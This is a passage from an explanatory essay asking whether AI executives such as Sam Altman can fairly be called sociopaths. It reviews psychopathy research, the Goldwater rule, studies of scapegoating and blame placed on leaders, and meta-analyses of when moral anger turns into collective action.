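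*The Endurance of Uncertainty* recounts the British social scientist Barbara Wootton's objection to all these categories. Doctors infer the disorder from the bad acts, she argued, and then use the disorder to explain those acts. "He lied because he is a sociopath" is circular if the lies are the only evidence that he is one. To avoid this, a psychiatrist needs evidence from elsewhere in the person's life, such as their childhood, marriage or friendships.

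### Hare's checklist

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, developed the standard measure of psychopathy, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, mainly through work with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 for how well each fits. Researchers usually call someone a psychopath if they score 30 or more out of 40, and some use 25 as the threshold for a milder, "subclinical" form. These cut-offs are conventions, since most evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree.

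Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, set out the items in four groups:

- four on dealing with other people: superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying and manipulation;
- four on emotion: lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility;
- five on way of life, including impulsivity, irresponsibility and a constant need for stimulation;
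- five on antisocial conduct, including juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record.

The remaining two items concern promiscuity and short-lived relationships.

Press reports about an executive mostly bear on the first group of items. Someone who got full marks on all four would have 8 points. Full marks on the emotional items as well would bring the total to 16, a little over half the threshold. Babiak and colleagues likewise argue that being manipulative or cold does not make someone a psychopath, because the term implies high levels of all four kinds of trait, over many years and in many settings.

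The checklist may miss psychopaths who are successful, though. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose description of psychopathy in the 1940s influenced Hare, thought that many psychopaths never commit a crime. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) note in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that Hare's checklist puts more weight on criminality than Cleckley did, because Hare developed it in prisons. An executive could therefore fit Cleckley's description and still score well under 30.

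### Why a profile is not an examination

*Analysing Joker*, a psychiatric reading of the film *Joker*, considers whether its violent main character has antisocial personality disorder. He shows several of the symptoms, but the diagnosis also requires evidence of conduct problems before age 15, and the film shows nothing from that period. Magazine profiles of chief executives usually lack this evidence too.

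Farrow and Marantz had far more evidence than a film provides, and more than many psychiatrists get. But they were investigating whether people could trust Altman at work, and a rater would also need to know about his adolescence, his close relationships and how he treated people who had no quarrel with him. Swartz's remark is supported by even less evidence, since his friend passed on his verdict but not the observations that led to it. Swartz may have had excellent reasons for distrusting Altman, but people also distrust many others who have no disorder.

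The same conduct also fits quite different characters. A person who tells two colleagues opposite things on the same afternoon might be desperate to avoid an argument, as Altman describes himself, might believe whatever he is saying, as Farrow suspects of Altman, or might have no conscience.

### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists have a rule against diagnosing public figures from a distance, adopted after an embarrassment in 1964. The magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026). Of the 2,417 who answered, 1,189 said he was not. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

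In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association added the *Goldwater rule* to its code of ethics. The rule forbids members to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have the person's consent. *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* gives three reasons for it. Commenting anyway ignores the need for consent, skips the history-taking and personal examination that a sound opinion depends on, and may stigmatize people who do have a mental illness. The association also applies the rule to comments on behavior and symptoms, even when the member names no disorder.

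The rule binds only the association's members. *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent*, in Psychiatric News, reports that other professions may set their own standards. The rule did not restrain Swartz, the OpenAI director or the journalists who quoted them. But its reasoning about method applies even more strongly to them, because if a psychiatrist with decades of practice can't diagnose someone from a distance, a colleague from a start-up program can't either.

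Some clinicians think the Goldwater Rule requires too much silence. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) weighs it against a doctor's right to speak from conscience about the stability of people in high office. In spring 2026, 36 psychiatrists and other health professionals temporarily set the rule aside to call President Donald Trump unfit, according to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026). The case for speaking out is strongest when the person holds great power and will never agree to an examination, as is true of AI executives. But the facts that would alarm a psychiatrist about an executive, such as what he told his board about a safety test, also alarm other people, so a witness can give the warning by reporting them.

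### Are chief executives unusually likely to be psychopaths?

In 2002 Hare told a meeting of the Canadian Police Association, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." A journalist was in the room, and the line spread around the world within days. In 2010 Babiak and colleagues published a study of psychopathy in companies, which people still cite for the claim that about 4 percent of executives are psychopaths.

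Babiak consulted for seven companies in the United States, ranging in size from 150 to more than 40,000 employees. He scored 203 managers and professionals whom their employers had picked for management training, using interviews, personnel files and talks with their colleagues. Eight of them, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or more. Four-fifths scored between 0 and 3, and the average was 3.64, compared with about 22 for male offenders.

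To compare these managers with the general public, the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist. The typical manager scored slightly lower than the typical member of the public, but 3 percent of the managers reached the equivalent of the threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of the public. Colleagues rated the high scorers as better communicators and strategic thinkers but much worse team players. Their bosses gave them poor appraisals, but several still held senior posts.

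This is weak evidence for any claim about chief executives. Babiak did all the scoring himself, and the companies chose who took part. Even if the 203 people had been a random sample, eight positives would be consistent with a true share of about 2 to 8 percent. The study gives job titles for seven of the nine people who scored 25 or above, and none of the seven was a chief executive. Hare himself said that nobody could generalize the 4 percent figure to managers, chief executives or the financial industry, in a statement quoted in Language Log's *Bible Science stories, revisited*.

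*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective when they do. Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite. Men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them got worse ratings for the same behavior. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that a little boldness may help a leader make hard decisions. These tendencies are mostly far below the level a clinician would diagnose.

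The more popular figure, that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, goes back to a September 2016 media release from the Australian Psychological Society, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*. It reported research by Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student at Bond University, and his colleagues, who found "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits in 21 percent of 261 supply chain management professionals. The Independent called them "corporate bosses", but they were purchasing and supply staff who belonged to an Australian organization and had filled in a questionnaire about themselves.

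Their questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised, is scaled so that the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The researchers counted anyone who scored 65 or above. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of ordinary people would reach that mark, so these supply professionals were perhaps three times as likely as other people to score high. The media release implied a much larger gap by comparing their 21 percent with a figure of one in 100 for the general community.

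The claim that this research "was retracted" is only partly right. A journal withdrew a review article by Katarina Fritzon and Brooks in June 2017. Fritzon, who had supervised Brooks, told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had accidentally paraphrased a passage from another student's thesis, thinking it was Brooks's. Nobody is reported to have found a fault in the data. The survey is in a book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, which Bond University lists without a retraction notice. The better objection is that the survey was not about chief executives.

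Sanz-García and colleagues found that estimates depend heavily on the instrument. Across 15 studies of the general population, researchers who used Hare's checklist or its short version classed 1.2 percent of people as psychopaths, while those who used other methods classed 5.4 percent. For workers in companies and other organizations, the combined figure was 12.9 percent, but it came from only three studies, including the Australian one, with 668 people in total, and the plausible range was 3.2 to 24.7 percent. However, Croom, Fritzon and Brooks (2021), in *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships*, found higher rates than earlier studies had, and a link between psychopathy and seniority that Babiak and colleagues had looked for and not found.

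WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* applied Hare's checklist to six chief executives, all from companies that had collapsed or gone through a scandal, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. It reports that weak ethical safeguards encouraged the executives to act on their worst tendencies, which weakened the safeguards further. Six men chosen for their scandals can't show how common psychopathy is, but the finding matches the trouble at OpenAI, where people disagree about whether the chief executive undermined the safeguards or the safeguards were never strong enough.

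### Would a psychopath deserve the blame?

If a qualified rater examined an executive and gave him a score of 33, most critics would think this the worst thing they could learn about him, but some philosophers would treat it as a partial defense.

The reason goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson noticed that we ordinarily treat people as partners in a relationship, and that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to this *participant attitude*. If someone steps on your hand by accident, you drop the resentment, but you still regard the person as someone who owes you consideration. But if you think the person can't take part in moral life at all, for example because of severe mental illness, you tend to adopt what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or avoid the person. You may still be afraid. In Strawson's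 words, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

Calling someone a sociopath can express two conflicting attitudes. As advice never to trust him, it reflects the objective attitude, like a warning about a dangerous dog. But people who use the word are usually furious and want him to be ashamed of himself, which would be odd if they really believed he was incapable of shame.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in "The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited" (2007) that psychopaths are not fully blameworthy. He relies on a test that psychologists first gave to children. Most young children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in British secure hospitals did not draw this distinction. Levy concludes that psychopaths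 know that hurting people is against the rules but can't see why it is worse than breaking any other rule. Because they did not choose this limitation, he argues, it is unfair to blame them fully for what they do because of it.

The evidence has weakened since then. Blair's psychopaths had treated every rule as a moral one, possibly to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave prisoners a version of the test and told them how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so condemning everything no longer worked. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. In 2014 Levy made a further argument that does not depend on the test. Someone might learn which acts are wrong the way a visitor learns local customs, without appreciating what it is to be harmed. If so, Levy thinks, his wrongs do not carry the same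 disrespect as anyone else's.

Matthew Talbert disagrees. In his view, victims resent that the wrongdoer knew what the act would do and did not count it as a reason to stop. Resenting a psychopath is therefore fitting because, unlike a falling rock, he can judge that the harm is no reason to stop, even if he could never be brought to see what is wrong with that judgment. T. M. Scanlon also holds that people can be open to moral criticism without being able to appreciate its force. Gary Watson takes a position in between. He thinks a psychopath's cruelty is his own and reflects badly on him, but that it makes no sense to demand that he answer for it as a fellow member of the moral community.

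Levy and Talbert disagree about whether treating someone with disregard requires understanding what you are disregarding. Either way, a diagnosis of psychopathy does little to help critics of AI executives. If Levy is right, a critic who establishes that an executive is a psychopath has given him an excuse. If Talbert is right, the executive is to blame because he knew what his deception would do to people and went ahead, and a critic can show that without any diagnosis.

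Listeners may not follow the philosophy. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery gave 181 American state judges a hypothetical case about a violent offender diagnosed with psychopathy. Judges who also read a biological explanation of the condition sentenced him to 12.8 years on average, compared with 13.9 for those who did not. Both averages were well above the nine years or so that the judges usually gave for that crime. The label seems to have made the man look more dangerous, and the explanation offset only a little of that effect. Many people who say "sociopath" also mean nothing clinical by it. They use a medical word to emphasize their contempt for someone they find shockingly indifferent, and Levy's argument does not apply to them.

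### An allegation that someone can check

Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about a safety review is a good comparison because the accusation is specific. OpenAI's lawyers either cleared the model to skip the review or did not, and their emails and recollections, along with the messages between Altman and Murati, could help show which. Altman could answer that he had misunderstood the legal advice, and people could check that too. Murati also took a risk in making the accusation, since lying under oath is a crime.

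Nobody can do much to check whether an executive is a sociopath. If he denies it charmingly, his charm can count as evidence, because charm is on the checklist for psychopathy. If he behaves well for years, a believer can say that he is good at hiding it, an idea reflected in the title of Cleckley's book on psychopathy, *The Mask of Sanity*. The executive therefore has no way to clear himself, and a board or regulator learns nothing from the accusation about what to look for.

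Blaming a disordered personality also narrows the suggested remedies to removing the person and keeping similar people out. Brooks and Fritzon developed a personality inventory that they hoped companies would use in recruitment, and Landay, Harms and Credé also recommend better screening. Screening could help with ordinary managers, though the companies Babiak studied already had poor reviews of their high scorers and still regarded some of them as future leaders. It would do nothing about the founders of AI companies, because they never applied for their jobs.

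If Murati is right about the clearance, a board can make Altman correct the record, cut his pay or fire him. It can also require the lawyers to send any exemption from safety review directly to the reviewers in writing, so that nobody has to rely on the chief executive's word. If the emails show that the lawyers did give clearance, he is exonerated on that point, but the rule about written exemptions would still be sensible.

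## Why do people look for one person to blame?

More people argue about whether Sam Altman is a liar than about written exemptions from safety review. One good reason is that Altman is powerful and the accusations against him are serious. Psychologists have found other reasons, which would lead people to blame one person even if that person had caused little of what went wrong. Journalists and companies also have their own reasons for giving the public someone to blame.

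### Reading character into conduct

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and told them that another student had written it in an exam. Some read a defense of Castro and others a criticism. They also saw the exam question, which either let the writer pick a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

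When the writers chose their own side, the students rated the pro-Castro writer at 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer at 17.4, which was reasonable. When the instructor had assigned the side, the essay was poor evidence of what its writer believed, but the students still rated the pro-Castro writer at 44.1 and the anti-Castro writer at about 23. Knowing that the side was assigned only halved the gap between the ratings, when it should have closed most of it. Psychologists call this the *correspondence bias*, or the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain what people do by what they are like and to give too little weight to their situation.

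The students did take the situation into account, though. They moved their estimates a long way, and they disagreed most about the writer who had orders to defend Castro, whom some took at face value and others barely judged. Jones and Harris concluded only that people "perhaps do not weight these factors as heavily" as a rational analysis would require. They also worried that some students had missed the instructions, so they ran a second version with debate speeches. Some students first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but the tendency persisted.

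Researchers have repeated the result for over thirty years and with many other topics, according to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page on the bias. It is less clear how far the result holds across cultures. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean students made the same mistake as Americans in the basic experiment, but corrected for it more after experiencing the writer's situation themselves. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of a related claim, that people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character. He found an average difference close to zero, but the difference did appear for bad events, which are the ones that matter for blame.

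The Castro essay is also an extreme case because its writer had no choice, whereas nobody ordered Altman to negotiate with the Pentagon. Executives under competitive pressure can refuse or resign, though they would lose a lot by doing so, and blaming everything on the race between companies would be the opposite mistake. The experiments suggest that people who know about the race will allow for it, but probably not enough.

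### A face to punish

People also punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when the identification gives them no useful information, as Small and Loewenstein (2005) found in *The Devil You Know*. The contrast is roughly between fining player number 4 and setting a fine for a player about to be chosen by a draw. People reported more anger at the identified wrongdoer, which accounted for the harsher punishment. In a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive is usually the only one the public can identify.

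A company is an odd target for blame. In four experiments, *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) found that people think companies can have intentions but can't feel pain. Companies therefore make people angry when they do harm but get little sympathy when they suffer it. The exceptions were senior executives, who had led companies themselves, and cases where the researchers gave a familiar brand, Google, human qualities.

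If a company can't feel pain, punishing it may not be very satisfying. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* (Tang and Gray, 2018) compares two American cases. Toyota paid a record fine of $1.2 billion for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, and people demanded tougher sanctions. The drug company Valeant paid about a tenth as much for price gouging but also fired its chief executive, and people seemed more satisfied. Tang and Gray acknowledge that two cases prove little, so they ran experiments.

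In one experiment, 200 people read about Wired Up, an invented electronics firm. Half saw a picture of its headquarters and half saw a picture of its chief executive, "Wendy Umbach". Everyone then read that the firm had used child labor, and that furious members of the public had insulted it online and mailed it threats. Those who had seen the chief executive rated their satisfaction with this punishment at 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.79 for those who had seen the building. A preregistered repeat with 668 people produced the same pattern. In another version, the threats went either to the chief executive alone or to every manager and employee, and people were more satisfied when they went to the chief executive alone (3.13 against 2.73).

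These differences were about half a point, and average satisfaction was below the middle of the scale every time, so a visible boss made the punishment only a little less disappointing. The punishment was also uncomfortable to ask about, and eight years later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

In another of their experiments, some people read that a chief executive had a "rich inner life", and others that he was "an empty human shell without an inner life". The first group found the punishment more satisfying (2.94 against 2.46). Critics who persuade the public that an executive is a "sociopath" with no feelings might therefore make punishing him less satisfying. But the second group found the punishment about as satisfying as people did when they read no description of him (2.55), so the effect came mostly from making him seem more human.

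People can be angry at a company without having a particular person to blame. Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015) describes an experiment by Mark Plitt and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine, in which people reacted somewhat more negatively to a corporation's bad act than to the same act by a person. But people who are angry at a company have trouble finding a target. After BP's oil spill in 2010, angry drivers turned on BP-branded gas stations. BP had sold its stations years earlier, so the drivers mostly hurt small-business owners. Shoemaker (2019) recounts that people then struggled to find other targets, and that the anger quickly faded.

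Companies can make the target of blame even harder to find. Knight and Goldstein (2026), in *Ambiguous Actorhood*, asked 802 Americans to read a short news article about Fincorp, an invented financial company involved in illegal tax evasion. In one version Fincorp acted directly, in another through a subsidiary, and in a third through a joint venture with a complicated structure. Blame for Fincorp fell from 4.62 to 4.22 to 3.94 on a five-point scale. Readers blamed everyone less, rather than shifting blame to the other companies, and found it harder to say who was responsible. Blame fell even when the article named Fincorp itself as the target of the tax investigation.

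This helps to explain why so much criticism of OpenAI is aimed at Altman. Few outsiders could say whether its nonprofit board, its business arm or Microsoft is behind a given decision, but most know who Altman is. Knight and Goldstein asked only about companies, so their findings can't show that people blame the chief executive when a company's structure confuses them. But critics who do so are at least blaming someone who can respond.

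### Giving leaders too much credit

It is hard to prove that people exaggerate a leader's influence, because usually nobody knows how much the leader contributed to the result. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, avoided this problem by using a game in which everyone does best if all the players cooperate. Small groups almost always manage it and large groups rarely do. After two or three rounds, the researchers picked a random player as "leader" to give a speech urging the others to cooperate. The small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, as they would have with almost any leader, but the players still thought the small groups had better leaders.

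In 1985, James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich named this habit the *romance of leadership*. They argued that people overrate leaders because it helps them make sense of events too complicated to follow. Bligh and Schyns, in *The Romance Lives On*, report that in three of their experiments people attributed very good or very bad results to the leader more than to subordinates or outside causes, and that this tendency grew as results became more extreme. Chief executives do account for some of the difference between companies, so people who think this way are exaggerating a real influence.

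If this theory were right, AI executives would be especially exposed to blame, because their companies' results have been extreme and many people expect something worse. But the theory has done badly in recent tests. *An Exploration of Romance of Leadership in Times of Crisis* (Schyns, Vogelgesang Lester and Hammond, 2025) repeated one of the 1985 experiments with more people and did not reproduce its result. Participants did not hold leaders more responsible in a crisis, and in a second study they held them less responsible. They also gave leaders more credit for success than blame for failure. One part of the theory did hold up, since people attributed more to leaders when the outcome was unexpected.

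In *The Romance of Leadership*, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues tested a follow-up claim from 1987 that people think better of a company's results when they believe its leader produced them. They wrote a fact sheet about an invented drug company and credited the same figures to its leadership, its employees, the market or government regulation. Neither 292 business students nor 448 working adults reliably rated the company higher when its leaders got the credit. Two further studies, which included failing companies and female leaders, did not support the claim either.

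Bligh and Schyns also describe a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder, who found that blame, unlike credit, rises through a hierarchy, so people at the top get more blame than credit. That is close to the opposite of the 2025 result. The experiment by Weber and colleagues is better evidence that people misjudge leaders, because the researchers knew the true cause. It is still uncertain whether people are especially inclined to blame leaders when things go wrong.

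### Enemies, control and guilt

People could make the errors of judgment described so far without caring much about the outcome. They may also want a culprit.

In 2010 Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild proposed that having a powerful enemy can be comforting. Accidents, illness and economic collapse can strike anyone for no reason. If an enemy is behind the trouble, the world is at least orderly, and you can hope to understand the enemy or resist him. In one experiment, around the 2008 American presidential election, they reminded some participants of dangers they could not control. Those people believed more readily that the candidate they opposed was conspiring to win unfairly. In another experiment, people attributed more influence to an enemy mainly when society seemed disordered. In a third, people whose sense of control was under threat felt safer and more in control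 after thinking about an enemy of uncertain power.

AI seems likely to trigger this motive because its dangers are large and hard to picture, and an ordinary person can do almost nothing about them. Believing that Sam Altman is in control and making bad decisions may be less frightening than believing that several companies are racing toward something none of them fully understands, with nobody in control. If the researchers are right about disorder, people would be less interested in culprits when their government looks able to handle the problem.

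In 2012, Rothschild, Landau, Sullivan and Keefer added a second motive, relieving guilt. They told some people that environmental damage resulted from their own behavior and told others that it had no known cause. Both groups then blamed a scapegoat more. Guilt accounted for the effect in the first group, and a reduced sense of control accounted for it in the second. Giving people a chance to feel good about their own morals beforehand weakened the scapegoating that came from guilt, while reminding them of their personal control weakened the scapegoating that came from feeling less in control.

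Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and worries about what it will do to other people's jobs has a small motive of the first kind, guilt, and so does an engineer who took a large salary to build it. Both would be relieved if the trouble were all Altman's doing. This is a guess, because the experiments were about other subjects. The two motives would also call for different answers. People who want to feel in control need a clear explanation, and an account of how competition drives the companies might serve them as well as a villain does. It would do less for people who feel guilty, because they are bothered by their own part in the competition.

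### The supply of culprits

News reports often influence whom people blame. For his 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news and then asked them who was responsible for problems such as poverty. *Episodic* reports follow a particular person or event, and *thematic* ones cover general conditions. Viewers who watched a report about one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while those who watched a report about national poverty rates put more of the responsibility on society and government. The effect depended on the subject, since viewers blamed society for unemployment whichever kind of report they saw.

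Iyengar's viewers were judging people with very little power. A story told through a chief executive probably also shifts responsibility onto the individual, but the executive may deserve more of it.

Musk v. Altman was easy to report as a single episode, with two famous enemies, a courtroom and a verdict. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, Roth (2026) complains that the coverage treated the public as bystanders at a contest between rivals and buried questions about how the technology would affect them. He repeats the journalism professor Jay Rosen's advice to report "not the odds, but the stakes." Reporters could have used the same testimony to explain how a charity came to control one of the most valuable companies in the world, though that story is harder to write and has no winner.

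Journalists also depend on sources, who are often other executives. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Sun Hyun Park and James Westphal on what chief executives tell journalists about other companies' poor results. White male chief executives were more likely to blame a company's leadership when its chief executive was a woman or from a racial minority. So journalists can get ready-made explanations based on character from people with an interest in them. Farrow says, for example, that Altman's rivals were passing around dossiers about him.

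Pundits may blame one person to avoid sounding left-wing. *How the new era of CEO supervillains are trapped*, a blog post from January 2026, attributes the bad behavior of technology executives to their shared belief that their companies must keep growing or lose to the next start-up. One commenter replied that writers who criticize large corporations risk sounding like leftists, so they call the man in charge a jerk instead.

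Companies themselves made their founders famous. A founder with a story attracts investors, staff and free publicity, and social media makes the story easier to tell. But after hearing for years that one man's vision built the company, the public will expect him to answer for what it does. Bligh and Schyns quote Chao Chen and Meindl, who wrote in 1991 that press images of leaders "feed and expand our appetites for leadership products", a term that covers villains as well as heroes.

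A famous boss is also useful to a company in a scandal. Tang and Gray invented a restaurant that had given more than 30 customers food poisoning, and varied whether it apologized through its logo, a server or its chief executive. The server and the chief executive had the same name and photograph. People trusted the restaurant most when the chief executive apologized (4.63 out of 7, against 4.19 for the server and 4.05 for the logo), and they were also more willing to forgive it. Gala reports in *Investors prefer ‘I’ over ‘we’ when CEOs apologize* that preliminary research suggests the stock market also responds better when a boss takes the blame personally. According to *Saving face?*, however, people who see a company's representative smile while apologizing think the apology is insincere and lose confidence in the company, and the damage is worse when the representative is more senior.

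### Firing someone to protect the company

The company can go further and dismiss someone. This may be a fair response to what the person did, but it is scapegoating if the person takes more blame than they deserve so that the company can take less.

*Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations* suggests why boards might dismiss a chief executive after a failure without being fooled or especially cynical. In Formula One racing, the drivers with the worst results are the most likely to lose their jobs, although they are not the least skilled, presumably because the very worst results often involve bad luck. The paper attributes such decisions to uncertainty about what other people understand. A team's managers may know that a driver was unlucky, but if they keep him and he fails again, everyone else will say they should have known. High-status teams were the exception, presumably because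 they can withstand the criticism. A board that keeps an unpopular chief executive takes a similar risk.

Investors don't always share the public's view of who is at fault. In 1995 Naveen Khanna and Annette Poulsen compared managers at companies that later went bankrupt with managers at similar companies that did better. Investors had reacted similarly to both groups' decisions, and few of those decisions had lowered the share price. Khanna and Poulsen concluded that the managers people blamed for the bankruptcies were mostly scapegoats. But share prices only reflect what investors knew at the time, so they wouldn't reflect anything a manager was hiding.

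Companies also sometimes remove someone other than the person in charge. In a 1992 study, Warren Boeker followed 67 semiconductor companies over 22 years. When results were poor, chief executives with little power tended to lose their jobs, while powerful ones stayed and the managers below them left. BP replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, within months of the oil spill, but he was an employee the board could remove. The boards of Meta and OpenAI don't have that power over Zuckerberg and Altman, so if either company needs someone to blame, it will more likely be somebody the public has never heard of.

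### Can a biased judgment be true?

Most of these pressures would lead people to blame Altman whether or not he deserved it. If the public would be about as angry with an honest chief executive of OpenAI as with a dishonest one, then the amount of anger is almost no evidence of which he is. But it is no evidence that he is innocent either, because people who are quick to blame are sometimes right. Finding out whether he deserves blame requires looking at what he did.

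People have motives for structural explanations too. If competition forces every AI company to behave badly, then no executive is much to blame, which is convenient for executives. Altman's comparison of the industry's power struggles to the Ring of Power may be accurate, but it also makes any one person seem less responsible. Employees and customers can take as much comfort in blaming "the system" as in blaming a villain. Anyone who dismisses the critics because blaming a person is comforting should be equally suspicious of structural explanations, and judge both by the evidence about what companies and their leaders do.

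Most of the experiments also had people judge strangers from a page or two of text. Most of Altman's critics judge him in a similar way, but his main accusers worked with him. Bligh and Schyns suggest that people who work closely with a leader see the constraints on him and may judge him more realistically, though nobody had tested this when they wrote. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei worked under the same competitive pressure as Altman and still thought that he was much of the trouble. Their rivalry with him is a separate reason for caution, and the memos and messages they kept can help show how much weight to give that rivalry.

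## Does moral anger lead people to act together?

Whether anger at an executive is fair is a separate question from whether it leads people to act together. Psychologists have studied for decades what leads people to protest together, and have found that a sense of injustice is one of the best predictors, especially when it makes people angry. However, most of their evidence concerns anger at a government, a policy or another group, and most of it measures what people say they would do.

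### Belonging, grievance and the hope of winning

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined three explanations of protest that earlier researchers had often treated as rivals.

The oldest explanation for collective action is grievance. People protest when they think their group has been treated unfairly, and that judgment depends less on how badly off they are than on whom they compare themselves with. In an American study from 1949, military policemen were happier with their slow promotions than airmen were with fast ones, because the policemen weren't comparing themselves with airmen.

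In the 1970s critics pointed out that almost every society is full of injustice, so injustice alone can't explain why people protest at some times and not at others. They thought people act when they have the support of an organization and some chance of success. Psychologists call the belief that a group can solve its problem by acting together *group efficacy*.

The third explanation is *social identity*, meaning how strongly people feel they belong to a group. In the *social identity model of collective action*, belonging strengthens the other two. A nurse who cares a lot about being a nurse is quicker to resent how hospitals treat nurses and quicker to believe nurses could change it. She may also join a strike out of obligation, whatever she thinks of its chances of success.

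Van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 samples from earlier research. Collective action had a correlation of 0.35 with perceived injustice, 0.34 with efficacy and 0.38 with identification. If half the people in a town felt wronged and half the people joined a protest, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about two-thirds of those who felt wronged joined, compared with about a third of the others.

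Twenty-seven of the samples included measures of identification, injustice, efficacy and action, so the researchers could estimate the links among all four. They expressed each link as the rise in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in another. Identification had a direct link of 0.21 to action. It also had links of 0.26 to injustice and 0.19 to efficacy, each of which had a link of 0.28 to action. The two indirect routes therefore add 0.26 × 0.28 = 0.07 and 0.19 × 0.28 = 0.05, for a total of about 0.34. More than half of the connection between identification and action did not run through injustice or efficacy.

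Collective action was more strongly correlated with feelings than with judgments. The correlation was 0.49 when researchers asked people whether they were angry or resentful, and 0.34 when they asked only whether something was unfair. Someone who calmly agrees that AI companies answer to nobody is probably less likely to do anything about it than someone who is furious.

But nurses and students know which group they belong to, and it is less clear who the group is when people are angry about AI. The harms they fear would fall on nearly everyone, and readers of a magazine profile have little in common except having read it. The most effective collective action in Altman's story supported him. When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit over his firing, they already worked together, had somewhere else to go, and knew the company could not run without them. They did not all need to be angry, since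 Campbell signed the letter because she feared what would happen to the company otherwise.

Grievance also predicts action better when the problem is new and specific. Van Zomeren and colleagues separated long-standing disadvantages, such as discrimination, from sudden ones, such as a new tax or a plan for a wind farm near people's homes. The correlation between injustice and action was 0.41 for sudden disadvantages and 0.28 for long-standing ones, while identification predicted action equally well in both cases. Local campaigns against data centers closely fit the sudden kind. The residents live in the same place, the proposed site is known, and a town council can often reject the project.

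Anger may create the group. *Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries* describes a rival to the social identity model. In this rival model, people feel outrage first and then form a new identity around their shared anger. If that is right, a famous target might help at the beginning, because strangers need something in common and far more of them have heard of Altman than of any particular bill. But this would only be a start, because a movement also needs organizers, and Van Zomeren and colleagues found that identifying with a movement, such as feminism, predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group itself, such as women (0.43 against 0.34).

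### Intending to act and acting

Saying you would march is easier than marching. As of 2008, only 10 of the samples linking injustice to action had measured what people did. The correlation in those samples was 0.21, compared with 0.36 for intentions and 0.45 for general support.

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added a fourth motive, moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong. All four motives had medium-sized links to collective action. They also applied to people acting for a disadvantaged group they did not belong to. This matters here because most people angry at AI executives are angry on somebody else's behalf. However, the gap between intention and action remained, according to figures in the paper's online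 supplement.

| Correlation with collective action | Intentions, van Zomeren and colleagues | Behavior, van Zomeren and colleagues | Intentions, Agostini and van Zomeren | Behavior, Agostini and van Zomeren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Identification | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Moral conviction | not measured | not measured | 0.36 | 0.35 |

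In the imaginary town, the drop from 0.39 to 0.25 means that about 62 percent of the aggrieved people turn up instead of 70 percent, along with 38 percent of the others. Anger still makes people more likely to turn up, but organizers who count angry people will overestimate their crowd. Moral conviction, by contrast, predicted behavior about as well as it predicted intentions, though only ten samples measured behavior.

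Stated intentions can predict action. Dutch farmers who told De Weerd and Klandermans that they would join demonstrations and blockades were more likely than others to take part two years later.

### Which comes first

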